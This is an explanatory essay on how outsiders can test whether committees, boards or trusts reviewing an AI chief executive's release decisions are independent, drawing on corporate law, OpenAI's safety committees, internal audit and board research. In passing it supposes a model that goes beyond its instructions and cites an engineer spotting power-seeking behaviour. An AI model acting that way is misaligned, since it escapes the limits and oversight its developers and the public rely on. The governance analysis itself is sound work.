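# How to test whether a body that reviews a chief executive's AI risk decisions is independent

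## What an escalation body is and what independence means

An escalation body is a committee, council, board or trust that reviews disputed decisions and safety concerns raised by people in a company. Several developers of advanced AI have one. The chief executive usually decides whether to release a powerful model to the public and is also responsible for the company's growth. An escalation body can check the chief executive only if it is independent of them, and that independence is hard to establish.

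Suppose a company's safety staff test a newly trained model, find that it sometimes goes beyond its instructions, and advise against release. The chief executive reads their report, judges the remaining risk acceptable, and wants to release the model next week. Both may be sincere. The escalation path is the sequence of people and bodies the concern passes through until someone settles the disagreement. In this example, the chief executive is the decision maker, meaning the person whose decision is under review.

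OpenAI faced a milder version of this in September 2026, when it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced security concerns (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont mentions no disagreement between the researchers and management, so we can infer little from the episode about what would have happened if the chief executive, Sam Altman, had wanted to release the model anyway.

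### Who does what in a company

The chief executive runs the company from day to day and answers to the board of directors. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors normally decide by majority vote. They usually choose the chief executive, who often sits on the board too, and they can dismiss the chief executive.

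A board can delegate part of its work to a board committee, which consists only of directors. Within the limits that the board or the company's bylaws set, the committee can use almost all of the board's powers, though it cannot change the bylaws. An internal advisory group may have a similar name, but its members are typically employees, and management decides its role.

Shareholders own the company, but they have no right to manage its daily operations, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching texts. Some major transactions need their consent, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*, but releasing a product is ordinarily a business decision for the board. Shareholders can elect directors and, in most cases, remove them by majority vote without giving a reason. A chief executive who holds most of the votes therefore has that power over the directors.

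Some AI developers have added a trust or a nonprofit above the company. This works because a Delaware company can create a class of shares whose holder elects certain directors, and only that holder can remove them without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a share of this kind. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The body above OpenAI is a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

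### Bodies that advise, overrule or replace

Some bodies can only advise the chief executive. One example is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that assesses model risks and recommends safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions and can do so without the group's participation. If the safety staff in the example above persuaded such a group, the chief executive could still release the model. The group's advice would still have some value, because OpenAI has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and a chief executive who goes against written advice will find it hard to claim ignorance later.

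Other bodies have binding power, which means they can stop or change the chief executive's decision. A board of directors normally has it, and in the same framework OpenAI states that its board may reverse a decision or order a different course. A committee can have it too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved.

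Some bodies can only replace people. Anthropic's trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but does not manage the company's daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. To stop a release planned for next week, such trustees would have to change the board, and the new directors would have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. That is slow, and drastic for a dispute over a single model, so trustees may hesitate even when they think the staff are right. Still, directors who know the trustees can remove them have a reason to take the trustees' worries seriously before it comes to that.

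Bodies that can overrule the chief executive seem to be uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 developers and found board-level oversight of risk at only three: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver and, in a weaker form, Anthropic. In most of the 12, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. Companies' internal controls may be stronger or weaker than their published policies.

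### Independent of whom, and over what

Courts judge a director's independence in relation to particular people and decisions, although people often speak of it as a personal trait, like honesty. In *Beam ex rel. Martha Stewart Living Omnimedia, Inc. v. Stewart*, Chief Justice Veasey (2004) wrote that a court has to ask "independent from whom and independent for what purpose?" A shareholder wanted the company to sue Martha Stewart, its chairman and chief executive, over an allegedly illegal sale of shares in another firm. The court had to determine whether the other directors could decide impartially about suing her. Directors who could not do so might still have been able to judge a printing contract impartially.

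Independence means independence from a particular person over a particular decision. For an escalation body, the person is the chief executive and the decision might be whether to release a model. The body lacks independence if the chief executive, alone or through others, can appoint, remove, outnumber or pay the majority of its members, or dissolve the body. It can also lack independence if most members have some other strong reason to defer to the chief executive.

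The Stewart case shows why a test of independence should not adopt the courts' standard of proof along with their question. Delaware judges presume that directors are faithful to their duties, and a shareholder must plead specific facts that raise a reasonable doubt. Stewart controlled over 94% of the votes, and the shareholder argued that the directors served only as long as Stewart tolerated them, but the court still upheld the dismissal of the claim. The presumption makes sense for judges deciding whether one shareholder may take control of a lawsuit from the board, but someone who wants to know whether a dangerous release would meet real opposition has no reason to start from it.

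A body can also be formally independent without being independent in practice. Charters, contracts and law provide formal independence. A body is independent in practice if its members do oppose the decision maker and keep their seats and powers afterwards. The Race to the Bottom's *Director Independence and the "Threat of Removal"* illustrates the difference with a 2014 Delaware case in which shareholders of Cornerstone Therapeutics challenged the independence of directors on a special committee. A director can pass the legal test and still face the threat of removal by a controlling shareholder.

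The best-known example in AI is OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, its nonprofit board used its formal power to remove Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts how he returned within days and most of the directors lost their seats. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, stayed on the board.

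Independence from investors is another separate matter, easily confused with independence from the chief executive. Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who attributes two purposes to the unusual structures at OpenAI and Anthropic: to shield governance from the pressure for profit, and to constrain the chief executive. A company can achieve one without the other. Rodrigues's *The Fetishization of independence* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law on company accounts and boards, equates independence with being an outsider who has no financial ties to the company. A safety expert with no shares in an AI developer would easily pass that test and be free of the investors, but would still depend on the chief executive if the chief executive chose them and could drop them the next year.

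Voting rights can work the same way. Under the share structure in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has one vote among the seven. The arrangement protects the company from impatient shareholders, but any protection from the founders has to come from the trust's separate power over the board.

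### Why AI risk decisions are a hard case

Most corporate checks are based on the idea that the people who can complain are the people who stand to lose, which is often untrue with a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. Anthropic has told prospective investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The victims of such an incident would mostly be outsiders without a vote. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a risk that seems reasonable to them may not seem reasonable to everyone else.

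The evidence is held inside the company, where staff run the tests, write up the results and know which problems the summary leaves out. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees, so a board can act properly and still approve a release that it would have stopped had it known more. Outsiders see less than staff do. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of them seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

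Reviewers may also have little time. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Two days later, Agence France-Presse reported that the rollout had started. OpenAI had warned earlier that the model might reach that level, so a reviewer would have had some notice, but anyone who wanted to contest the published finding before release had about two days. The *Preparedness Framework* also has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly, in which the SAG processes the report urgently and its chair coordinates any immediate response with the chief executive or a delegate. The clause does not mention the board, and a body that meets four times a year could easily learn of such a decision after the fact.

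### Caputo's argument for independence at two levels

Caputo argues that a safety function needs independence at two levels, the board and the staff. The board or trust must be able to stand up to the chief executive, or nobody can act on what the safety staff find. The staff need protection because otherwise even a powerful board learns only what the chief executive's appointees pass on.

He uses OpenAI's 2024 arrangements as an example. A preparedness team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG decided what to send to management and the board, management chose a response, and the board could veto it. But the chief executive appointed the SAG's members after consulting the board, and nothing in the policy protected them from removal. If the team saw a danger and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing. The board therefore relied on the chief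 executive's appointees for the information it needed to check the chief executive's decisions. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the chief executive or a delegate still appoints the members, for one-year terms, and picks the chair.

Caputo's remedy comes from American independent agencies, public bodies that the president cannot simply direct. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can quickly replace them all. They can be removed only "for cause", which means for listed faults such as misconduct and not for disagreeing. The bank funds itself from interest on government securities, so it does not depend on Congress for its budget. At an AI company, this would mean removal protections for safety staff, board approval of their appointment, and a fund for their work that does not depend on the company's growth.

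He concedes that this has drawbacks. Protected staff slow decisions down and take money from other work, and American courts have grown less friendly to independent agencies. He answers the courts' objection by arguing that insulation is more valuable in an AI company, whose duty to the public can conflict with its pursuit of profit, than in a government, where the president also serves the public. This argument seems right. He also thinks that outside regulation would still be necessary, and that even good institutions might fail as OpenAI's board did in 2023.

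The analogy is weakest on permanence. Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's protections into law, and a president cannot repeal a law alone. A company's safety staff would depend on policies that the company can change, and those policies offer little protection if the chief executive can rewrite them. OpenAI was already rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team, Caputo's example, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

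### The six checks

An outsider can test a body's independence from the chief executive with six checks, best taken in this order:

1. Follow the escalation path to its end, and see whether it is a loop, meaning that the final decision rests with the chief executive or with someone the chief executive controls.
2. Find out who appoints, replaces and removes the members, and whether anyone can dismiss them merely for disagreeing.
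3. Look at the members' pay, shareholdings and personal ties for reasons to defer to the chief executive.
4. Establish who can rewrite the body's mandate or abolish it.
5. Ask what the body learns, who selects that information, and whether staff can reach the members directly.
6. Determine whether the body's decisions bind the chief executive, and whether they would hold under pressure.

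## Tracing where an escalated concern ends up

The first test is to trace a concern from the person who raises it to the person or body that settles it. A safety policy may name several reviewers along the way. If they all owe their posts to the chief executive, together they may be no more of a check than one of them would be alone, so an outsider has to find out who controls each reviewer.

### The marking procedure

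1. List every person and body on the path, including whoever sorts the incoming concerns. Beside each, note who decides whether a concern moves on, and at the end write down who makes the final decision.
2. Mark the decision maker.
3. Mark each body that the decision maker controls through appointments, removals, votes, pay or the power to dissolve it. A single official counts as a body of one.
4. Mark each body that the marked people and bodies control, counting their powers together. Repeat until a round adds no new marks.
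5. See whether a concern can reach an unmarked body with binding power without the consent of anyone marked. The path is a check only if it can.

The repetition in step 4 is needed because control passes through intermediaries. A chief executive who has never met the members of a council still controls it if a subordinate picks them. Marked parties are counted together because they can act together. The other directors can easily outvote a chief executive who has one seat on a board of nine, but not if four of them are employees whom the chief executive can dismiss.

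The procedure always ends, because the list is finite and marks are never removed, and the order of marking doesn't change the result. A bigger problem is that companies often don't publish who appoints a body. It then helps to run the procedure twice, once with that body marked from the start and once assuming that nobody on the list controls it. The missing information matters only if the two results differ, and then it is the first thing to ask the company about. Emergency procedures need a separate trace, because they often skip some of the reviewers.

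### An example with five nodes

Suppose a company's escalation arrangements have five nodes: the chief executive, an advisory group, a risk officer, a council and a board committee. The chief executive appoints the advisory group and the risk officer, and the risk officer chooses the council. Nine directors choose the board committee by majority vote. The chief executive is one of the nine, and the other eight do not depend on the chief executive for their seats or income.

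A safety engineer objects to a release. The objection goes to the advisory group, then to the risk officer, and on appeal to the council, which sends its opinion to the chief executive for a final decision. The board committee can stop a release, but under company policy it considers only cases the chief executive refers to it.

| Node | Who chooses it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | (the decision maker) | Marked at the start |
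| Advisory group | Chief executive | Marked in round 1 |
| Risk officer | Chief executive | Marked in round 1 |
| Council | Risk officer | Marked in round 2 |
| Board committee | Nine directors, including the chief executive | Unmarked |

In round 3, only the board committee is left to consider. Choosing its members takes five votes and the chief executive has one, so the committee stays unmarked and the procedure stops.

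This company has an independent body with binding power, but the engineer's objection reaches that body only if the chief executive sends it. The objection passes through three reviewers and then comes back to the chief executive, who wanted the release. Someone who read only the organisation chart would not see this and might conclude that the chief executive faces a real check.

The company can fix this by giving the engineer the right to take the dispute straight to the board committee. The objection then reaches an unmarked body that can stop the release, and the company does not have to replace anyone or abolish anything. If only the risk officer could approach the committee, a marked official would control access to it, and the engineer would depend on that official's willingness to annoy the chief executive. The engineer also works for the chief executive and may be afraid to use the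 right, but nobody else can block it.

The repair also depends on the other eight directors. If four of them were executives whose jobs and salaries depended on the chief executive, five of the nine votes would be marked. The board committee would then be marked too, and the engineer's new right would still lead back to the chief executive, only through more steps.

### Why a loop fails

Suppose the council agrees with the engineer. It sends its opinion to the chief executive, who has already judged the risk acceptable. The chief executive may reconsider but does not have to, and the council cannot take the concern to anyone else.

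The council's members know before they write an opinion that a blunt one will probably not stop the release and may lose them the goodwill of the risk officer who chose them. So even if nobody tells them to, they have a reason to soften "do not release" to "release with additional monitoring", which the chief executive might at least accept. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI warns of a similar tendency one level higher up, where executives might tell their board what they think it wants to hear.

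The written record then misleads later readers. It shows that three bodies examined the model and that none opposed the release outright, but it omits that their opposition would have made no difference and that they knew this when they wrote. Schuett mentions a related worry about external audits, that being seen to be audited can matter more to an organisation's legitimacy than whether the audit has any substance. A loop may therefore leave outsiders worse informed than no review at all, since without one they would at least know that the chief executive had decided alone. This is an argument from incentives, and some people will say what they think even when it could harm them, but a safeguard should not depend on finding such people.

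The law has an old principle against such arrangements, *nemo iudex in sua causa*, which means that nobody may judge their own case. The leading English precedent is Bonham's Case of 1610, which held that a college of physicians with powers to punish unlicensed medical practice could not be both judge and party. James Madison gave the usual reason in *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay supporting the proposed American constitution, where he wrote that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment". Thomas Hobbes had earlier given a reason of fairness, which applies even to an unbiased judge, that if one side may judge the dispute, the other has an equal claim to judge it.

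The principle has limits, and Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, calls it a misleading half-truth in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012). Many American legislators set their own salaries, and each Supreme Court justice decides whether to step aside from a case. Sometimes no impartial decision maker exists, so whoever decides will be judging their own case. Sometimes one exists, but using one would sacrifice too much expertise, institutional independence or willingness to act. Vermeule concludes that anyone who objects that an arrangement breaks the principle must also ask whether the conflict is avoidable, and whether avoiding it would do more good than harm.

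The principle applies to release decisions only by analogy, because a chief executive is not a court, but Vermeule's two questions are still useful. A company with a working board can usually avoid the conflict by having directors other than the chief executive hear the dispute. The main drawback is that part-time directors will normally understand the model less well than the chief executive and the technical staff do. That seems a good reason to let the chief executive make the first decision, but it is a much weaker reason to let them hear the appeal as well.

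### OpenAI's committee of May 2024

OpenAI's original Safety and Security Committee came close to being a loop, in which a concern about the chief executive's decisions goes back to the chief executive. Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, alongside Bret Taylor, the chair, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five senior staff also sat on it: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. OpenAI announced the committee on 28 May 2024, the same month that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping AI under human control if it surpasses human intelligence. The committee's first task was to evaluate OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board.

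The committee's membership drew immediate criticism. IT Brew wrote in *OpenAI's new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* that the committee was unlikely to appease critics, and cited a TechCrunch report that it was made up of company insiders.

The marking procedure makes that complaint more exact. Altman and the five staff members held six of the nine seats. Because the five worked in the company he ran, they count with him, and the committee gets a mark. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined the board and the committee in June, which made it six of ten. It is unclear from the announcement whether the staff members could vote. If only the directors could, Altman had one vote of four, and the committee stays unmarked.

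Either way, the committee could only recommend, and the full board made the decision. Altman was only one of several directors, so on paper the path did not end with him. The weakness was earlier in the path, because the board relied on the committee to tell it how well management handled safety, and the committee included Altman, who led management, and five of his staff.

OpenAI published the results on 16 September in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The first recommendation was to establish independent governance for safety and security. The committee became a board oversight committee of four directors: D'Angelo, Seligman, Nakasone and Zico Kolter. Kolter, the chair, was a machine learning professor who had joined the board in August, during the 90-day review. The committee also gained the authority to delay launches. Fortune (2024) noted that it had previously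 only made recommendations.

Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's announcement does not mention him, but TIME attributes his departure to the first recommendation, because as chief executive he also oversaw the company's business operations. That explanation is plausible and fits the other changes, since Taylor and the staff experts left at the same time. If only Altman had left, five people who worked under him would have stayed on a committee that was supposed to be independent of him.

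### A path that openly ends with management

OpenAI also has an escalation path that it does not present as independent. Employees can email a "friction" address about anything that slows down their work (Forlini, 2026, *When OpenAI employees have a problem, they email this special address*). A vice president monitors the inbox, the leadership team decides which complaints to pursue, and Altman or Greg Brockman, the company's president, steps in if a complaint seems important enough. The complaints are about workplace matters, such as full car parks, a shortage of vending machines for IT equipment, and the process for granting credits to use OpenAI's models.

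Management controls every step on this path. That makes sense for parking complaints, because the chief executive has no particular stake in who gets a space and can get the problem fixed quickly. One former employee praised the system to Forlini because anybody could complain directly to Altman and he could act on it.

The same direct access helps when the recipient is neutral, but it would be useless in a dispute over a release, because the complaint would go to the person whose decision it challenged. The email address might even work against a safety team, because it is meant to remove obstacles, and a safety review that holds up a launch is an obstacle to the people waiting for it. A former team leader who had received dozens of these emails said that once Altman and Brockman back a complaint, whoever is responsible for the block is more or less told to "shut up and do it". Forlini reports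 no case in which anyone used the address against a safety review.

### Internal audit's two reporting lines

Large companies faced this problem long before AI developers did, and many use internal audit to deal with it. In corporate governance, this means a team that evaluates whether the company's risk management works and reports on it directly to the board. Its members are employees, so they need the chief executive's cooperation every day, but they must also be able to criticise what the chief executive does.

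The usual solution is to give the head of internal audit two reporting lines. Under the *Global Internal Audit Standards* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (2024), the profession's international body, the head of audit reports to the board on the substance of the work. The board approves the team's mandate, plan and budget, and authorises the head's appointment and removal. The head of audit often reports to a manager on administrative matters, preferably the chief executive, because reporting at that level gives the head access to senior executives and the standing to challenge them.

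The head of audit must also be able to meet the board without management in the room, at least once a year and ideally every quarter. If management and the head of audit disagree about an audit in a way that could hinder the auditors' work, the head of audit must give the board the facts. The standards list warning signs that independence is failing: management withholds records, narrows the scope of an audit, presses auditors to change their findings, or cuts the budget until they cannot do their job.

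The standards let the board authorise the head of audit's dismissal, but the board only gives senior management input on the head of audit's salary and performance reviews. This is a weakness, and on a strict reading of control it is enough to mark the head of audit. The arrangement can still break a loop, because the head of audit does not have to overrule anyone. In the five-node example, an internal auditor who learned of the engineer's objection could take it to the directors without the agreement of the chief executive or the risk officer.

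Where an organisation has no governing body, the standards' definition of "board" can also mean the head of the organisation and senior management. Both of the audit team's reporting lines then lead to the same people, so the team could follow the standards and still send a concern back to the people whose decisions raised it.

Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced AI need an internal audit function. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer can tell them how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell them how far to trust that estimate. The people who test a model during training are often the people who built it, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. If a company has promised to pause when its safeguards prove inadequate, its staff have a similar reason to judge them adequate, because a pause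 is very expensive. Auditors could sit in on the meetings, read the documents and interview the staff. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett gives the example of an engineer who sees signs of power-seeking behaviour in a model and whose research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up.

When Jonas Schuett wrote "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function", none of the leading developers seemed to have one, though he relied on public information. He says it is difficult to tell what internal audit would have changed in OpenAI's 2023 board crisis, in which directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. The research he cites links internal audit to better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls, but it comes from other industries. An auditor's skill at finding fraud may not carry over to judging a test for dangerous capabilities,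 and few people have experience of both AI and internal audit.

Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the auditors. They are independent on paper, but executives often find informal ways to influence them, and he describes staying independent as a constant struggle for every audit team. He recommends external auditors and independent testers to complement them. This seems right, and it means a second reporting line should count as a way out of the loop only if the auditors use it. One sign that they do would be a case in which they told the board something management would have preferred to leave out.

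### The objection that every internal path ends at the company

A sceptic could say that tracing does not test independence, because every internal path ends at the company. The directors on an unmarked committee still owe duties to the company and want it to succeed. On this view, moving the final decision from the chief executive to the board keeps it inside the company.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who resigned from OpenAI's board after Altman's reinstatement in 2023, hold a version of this view. In a May 2024 *Economist* article reported by TIME, they wrote that without external oversight "this kind of self-regulation will end up unenforceable", even with the best of intentions. They believe that independent boards do not go far enough and that governments have to regulate AI.

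A board that is independent of the chief executive can still approve a release that is good for the company and bad for everyone else, as the sceptic says, and an internal body cannot fully solve that problem. But the chief executive's interests can also differ from the company's. A chief executive who has promised investors a launch date may be willing to run a risk that could ruin the company, and directors who made no such promise can refuse. The marking procedure tests only whether a body is independent of the chief executive, but a body that passes can still stop the chief executive's mistakes.

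Outside bodies are not entirely free of this problem either. Vermeule points out that government agencies commonly write rules, prosecute violations and judge the cases themselves. No escalation path would pass a test that required the final reviewer to have no interests of its own. A better test is whether the final reviewer shares the particular interest that might distort the decision under review.

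A simple mark also doesn't show how much control someone has. In the five-node example, the chief executive has one vote of nine and would need four more to choose the board committee. If three of the other directors were dependent executives, the chief executive would need only one more. The committee is unmarked in both cases, but in the second a single new appointment could give the chief executive enough votes to choose it. Among marked bodies, a council whose members the risk officer can dismiss at any time is under tighter control than one whose members the risk officer chose but cannot remove. It therefore helps to write beside each node how many votes the marked parties have and how many more they would need for a majority.

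### What a looped body can still do

A body inside a loop can correct mistakes, even though it cannot win a disagreement. Suppose the chief executive approved the release because a summary left out a failed test. If the council finds the omission, the chief executive will probably want to know and may well change the decision. The council doesn't need to overrule the chief executive, because both wanted the same thing and the chief executive was only missing a fact. Much safety work may be like this, and expert reviewers are useful for it whoever appoints them. They can also suggest safeguards that make a release less dangerous.

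A review body can occasionally recommend a change to its own place in the company. In 2024, OpenAI's committee put independent governance first on its list of recommendations, even though Altman and some of his staff had been members. Public criticism may have influenced that recommendation as much as the members' candour did, and the full board had to adopt it before it could take effect.

A company does harm when it presents a review body as a check on the chief executive even though the body's escalated concerns end up back with the chief executive. A company that wants to keep such a body for its expertise can call it advisory and let dissenting members send their dissent directly to the board.

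## Checking who appoints, replaces and removes the members

Marking the bodies on an escalation path requires knowing who controls each one, which is usually clear from the rules for appointing and removing members. A chief executive who chooses most of the members can pick people who are likely to agree, and one who can also dismiss members doesn't need to choose well, because a member who turns out to disagree may be removed before the vote.

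### What to look up

The rules are usually in the company's charter and bylaws, in the agreement that sets up a trust, or in a committee's own charter. Private companies often keep some of these documents to themselves. An outsider needs to find out:

- Who nominates the candidates. If the chief executive draws up the list, whoever makes the formal appointment can only choose among people the chief executive finds acceptable.
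- Who appoints them. A chief executive who has to consult the board can ignore its objections, but one who needs its approval cannot.
- How long terms last, and whether they are staggered, meaning that they end in different years. If all terms end together, the appointer can replace everyone at once.
- Whether members can serve again. A member who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, which a single long term avoids.
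- What the grounds for removal are, and who decides whether they exist. Removal for cause means little if the chief executive decides what counts as cause.
- Who names the chair. The chair usually calls the meetings and sets the agenda, so a friendly chair can keep a dispute away from the other members until the model is out.
- Who fills a seat when a member leaves early.
- Who can change the number of seats.

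A weak answer on one point can cancel a strong answer on another. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve for one year, which, as Caputo points out, leaves the group little room to build institutional memory. Such short terms would also make a rule restricting removal almost irrelevant, because a chief executive who disliked a member's advice would have to wait at most a year for that member's term to end.

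### How fast a majority can change

Suppose a five-member body decides by majority vote, so three votes control it. Suppose also that none of the five sides with the chief executive at first, but everyone the chief executive appoints does. Real appointees are not always so loyal, but the assumption shows how much protection the rules give on their own.

If the chief executive can remove members at will and name their successors, he or she can replace a majority of the body in a single day. Long or staggered terms don't prevent this, because the chief executive doesn't have to wait for a term to end.

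If removal requires cause and one of the five terms ends each year, the chief executive fills one seat a year and has appointed three of the five members within two to three years, depending on how soon the first vacancy comes, or sooner if someone resigns. Longer terms slow this down. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors whose 14-year terms end two years apart, so a president who relies on expiring terms needs six to eight years to appoint a majority of four.

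A chief executive who can add seats and fill them can gain a majority without removing anyone. If the body grows from five seats to eleven, the six new members can outvote the original five. A removal rule doesn't prevent this, and the company can truthfully say that it has added expertise. President Franklin Roosevelt tried something similar in 1937, when he proposed a law that would have let him add up to six justices to the nine on the Supreme Court. The Senate stopped him, but a chief executive may need only a board resolution to add seats.

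Most bodies will have some members who already side with the chief executive, and then all of this goes faster. If a body has *n* seats and *a* such members, the chief executive needs enough vacancies to raise *a* above half of *n*. To win by enlargement alone, the chief executive has to add more than *n* − 2*a* seats. For a body of five:

| Members who already side with the chief executive | Vacancies needed | New seats needed |
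|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| One | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 1 | 2 |

One resignation can therefore reverse the majority on a body that splits three to two against the chief executive, even if its written rules are excellent.

A company can also give the chief executive a majority by abolishing seats. If two of five members side with the chief executive and the company abolishes two of the other three seats, the chief executive has two votes of three. Leaving those two seats empty has the same effect. Many bodies also need a quorum, a minimum number of members present, so enough empty seats will stop them from acting. That blocks a release if the body must approve it, but lets every release through if the body can only veto.

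The voting rule matters too. If four of the five members must vote to stop a release, two members loyal to the chief executive can keep the body from stopping it. The chief executive would then need to fill only two vacancies with loyal members, instead of the three needed under majority rule.

### Who should do the appointing

The board of directors is the obvious choice to appoint the members. Directors know the company, can look for the skills the body lacks, and answer to shareholders if they choose badly. But the body can be no more independent than the board. If the chief executive controls most of the directors, the marking procedure marks the body as well. The chief executive can stay out of the vote on appointments, which has no downside and helps a little, though the other directors will probably know whom the chief executive prefers.

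Outsiders such as a university, a professional association, a government agency or a trust could appoint the members instead. Anthropic's trust appoints directors of the company, for example. The chief executive has no vote in such an appointment. But outsiders often know little about the company or the candidates, and if they ask the chief executive to suggest names, the chief executive is nominating again. They may also leave seats empty for months. Outsiders also have their own interests, and a government that wants to use a model may not want a cautious reviewer.

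The members could also choose their own successors, as the boards of many charitable foundations do. The chief executive then cannot gain a majority of appointees by filling vacancies, however long he or she stays. But there may be nobody with the power to replace members who become careless or obstruct every release for poor reasons. Members will also tend to choose people like themselves, so the first appointments, which the company's founders usually make, matter for decades. Self-appointment does not protect members from pressure to resign either. The OpenAI board that dismissed Altman in 2023 chose its own members, and most of them were gone soon afterwards.

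Splitting the appointments is probably the best compromise. For example, the board could appoint two members, an outside institution could appoint two, and those four could choose the fifth. Even after every seat has changed hands, neither the board nor the institution will have filled a majority alone. The four may fail to agree on a fifth, so the rules need a way to break the deadlock without involving the chief executive. A court or the outside institution could have the power to remove members for serious misconduct, so that they are accountable to someone other than the person they review.

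### Directors who joined after the chief executive

A chief executive with no formal power to appoint directors may still have a large say in who joins the board. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, point out that chief executives at least approve the list of candidates, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. They asked whether directors who arrive this way are easier on the chief executive. They measured co-option as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, so a board of ten with four such directors scores 0.4.

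The S&P 1500 is an index of large, medium and smaller American companies. From 1996 to 2010, an average of 69% of directors at these companies were independent in the usual sense, meaning that they did not work for the company and had no other ties to it. Yet 47% of all directors had joined after the chief executive took office.

Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive after a bad year for the company's stock. Coles and colleagues found that this link was almost two thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, which is roughly eight co-opted directors on a board of ten instead of five. The same increase in co-option was associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year.

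The conventional measure, the share of independent directors, did much worse. It explained little about whether boards dismissed poor performers. It had no clear relationship with pay in two of the four calculations, and in the other two a higher share was associated with slightly higher pay, the opposite of what one would expect from tough supervision.

The researchers found the likely reason when they divided the independent directors into those who joined before the chief executive and those who joined after. Where more had joined after, the chief executive's dismissal depended less on performance and the chief executive's pay was higher, as with co-opted directors in general. The opposite held where more had joined before. So when a company calls its safety committee independent because no member works there, it also matters whether the members joined before or after the chief executive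 took office. An outsider can at least compare those dates.

These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A chief executive with a good record may gain more say over new directors and also survive a bad year that would have got another chief executive dismissed. Co-option also rises with a chief executive's length of service, which might account for the results, but they were similar after the researchers removed the part of co-option that length of service explains.

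A further test used a rule change in 2002, when the two main American stock exchanges began to require that most directors of a listed company be independent. Companies that fell short added independent directors, who by definition joined after the sitting chief executive, so co-option rose for a reason that had little to do with the chief executive's performance. The link between co-option and higher pay remained strong in this test. The effect on dismissals was in the same direction, but the evidence for it was weaker.

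The study has other limitations. Companies often describe dismissals as voluntary, so the researchers counted a departure as forced whenever the chief executive left before the age of 60, which must misclassify some people. And a board that fails to dismiss a chief executive after a bad year might still stop a dangerous release. It seems more likely that a board that defers on one kind of decision also defers on the other, but the researchers did not test this.

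A later paper, *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, links co-opted boards to more innovation. It suggests that managers who worry less about losing their jobs are more willing to attempt risky projects. This may benefit a maker of household goods, but it is a reason for concern when a body's purpose is to stop a chief executive from risking other people's lives.

The measure does not work at companies that their founders still run. Almost every director joined after the chief executive, so co-option is close to 1 whoever chose them. For example, directors elected by Anthropic's trust would count as co-opted even though the trust elected them. An outsider can learn very little from joining dates at these companies and would do better to check who proposed each member.

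### How researchers score central banks and regulators

Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in central banks. A government facing an election may want lower interest rates, and a governor who depends on the government may provide them. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They used 16 items, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and four of them concern the governor:

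- Term: more than eight years scores 1, and less than four scores 0.
- Appointment: a governor chosen by the bank's own board scores 1, and one chosen by one or two members of the government scores 0.
- Dismissal: a law that allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and a law that lets the government dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0.
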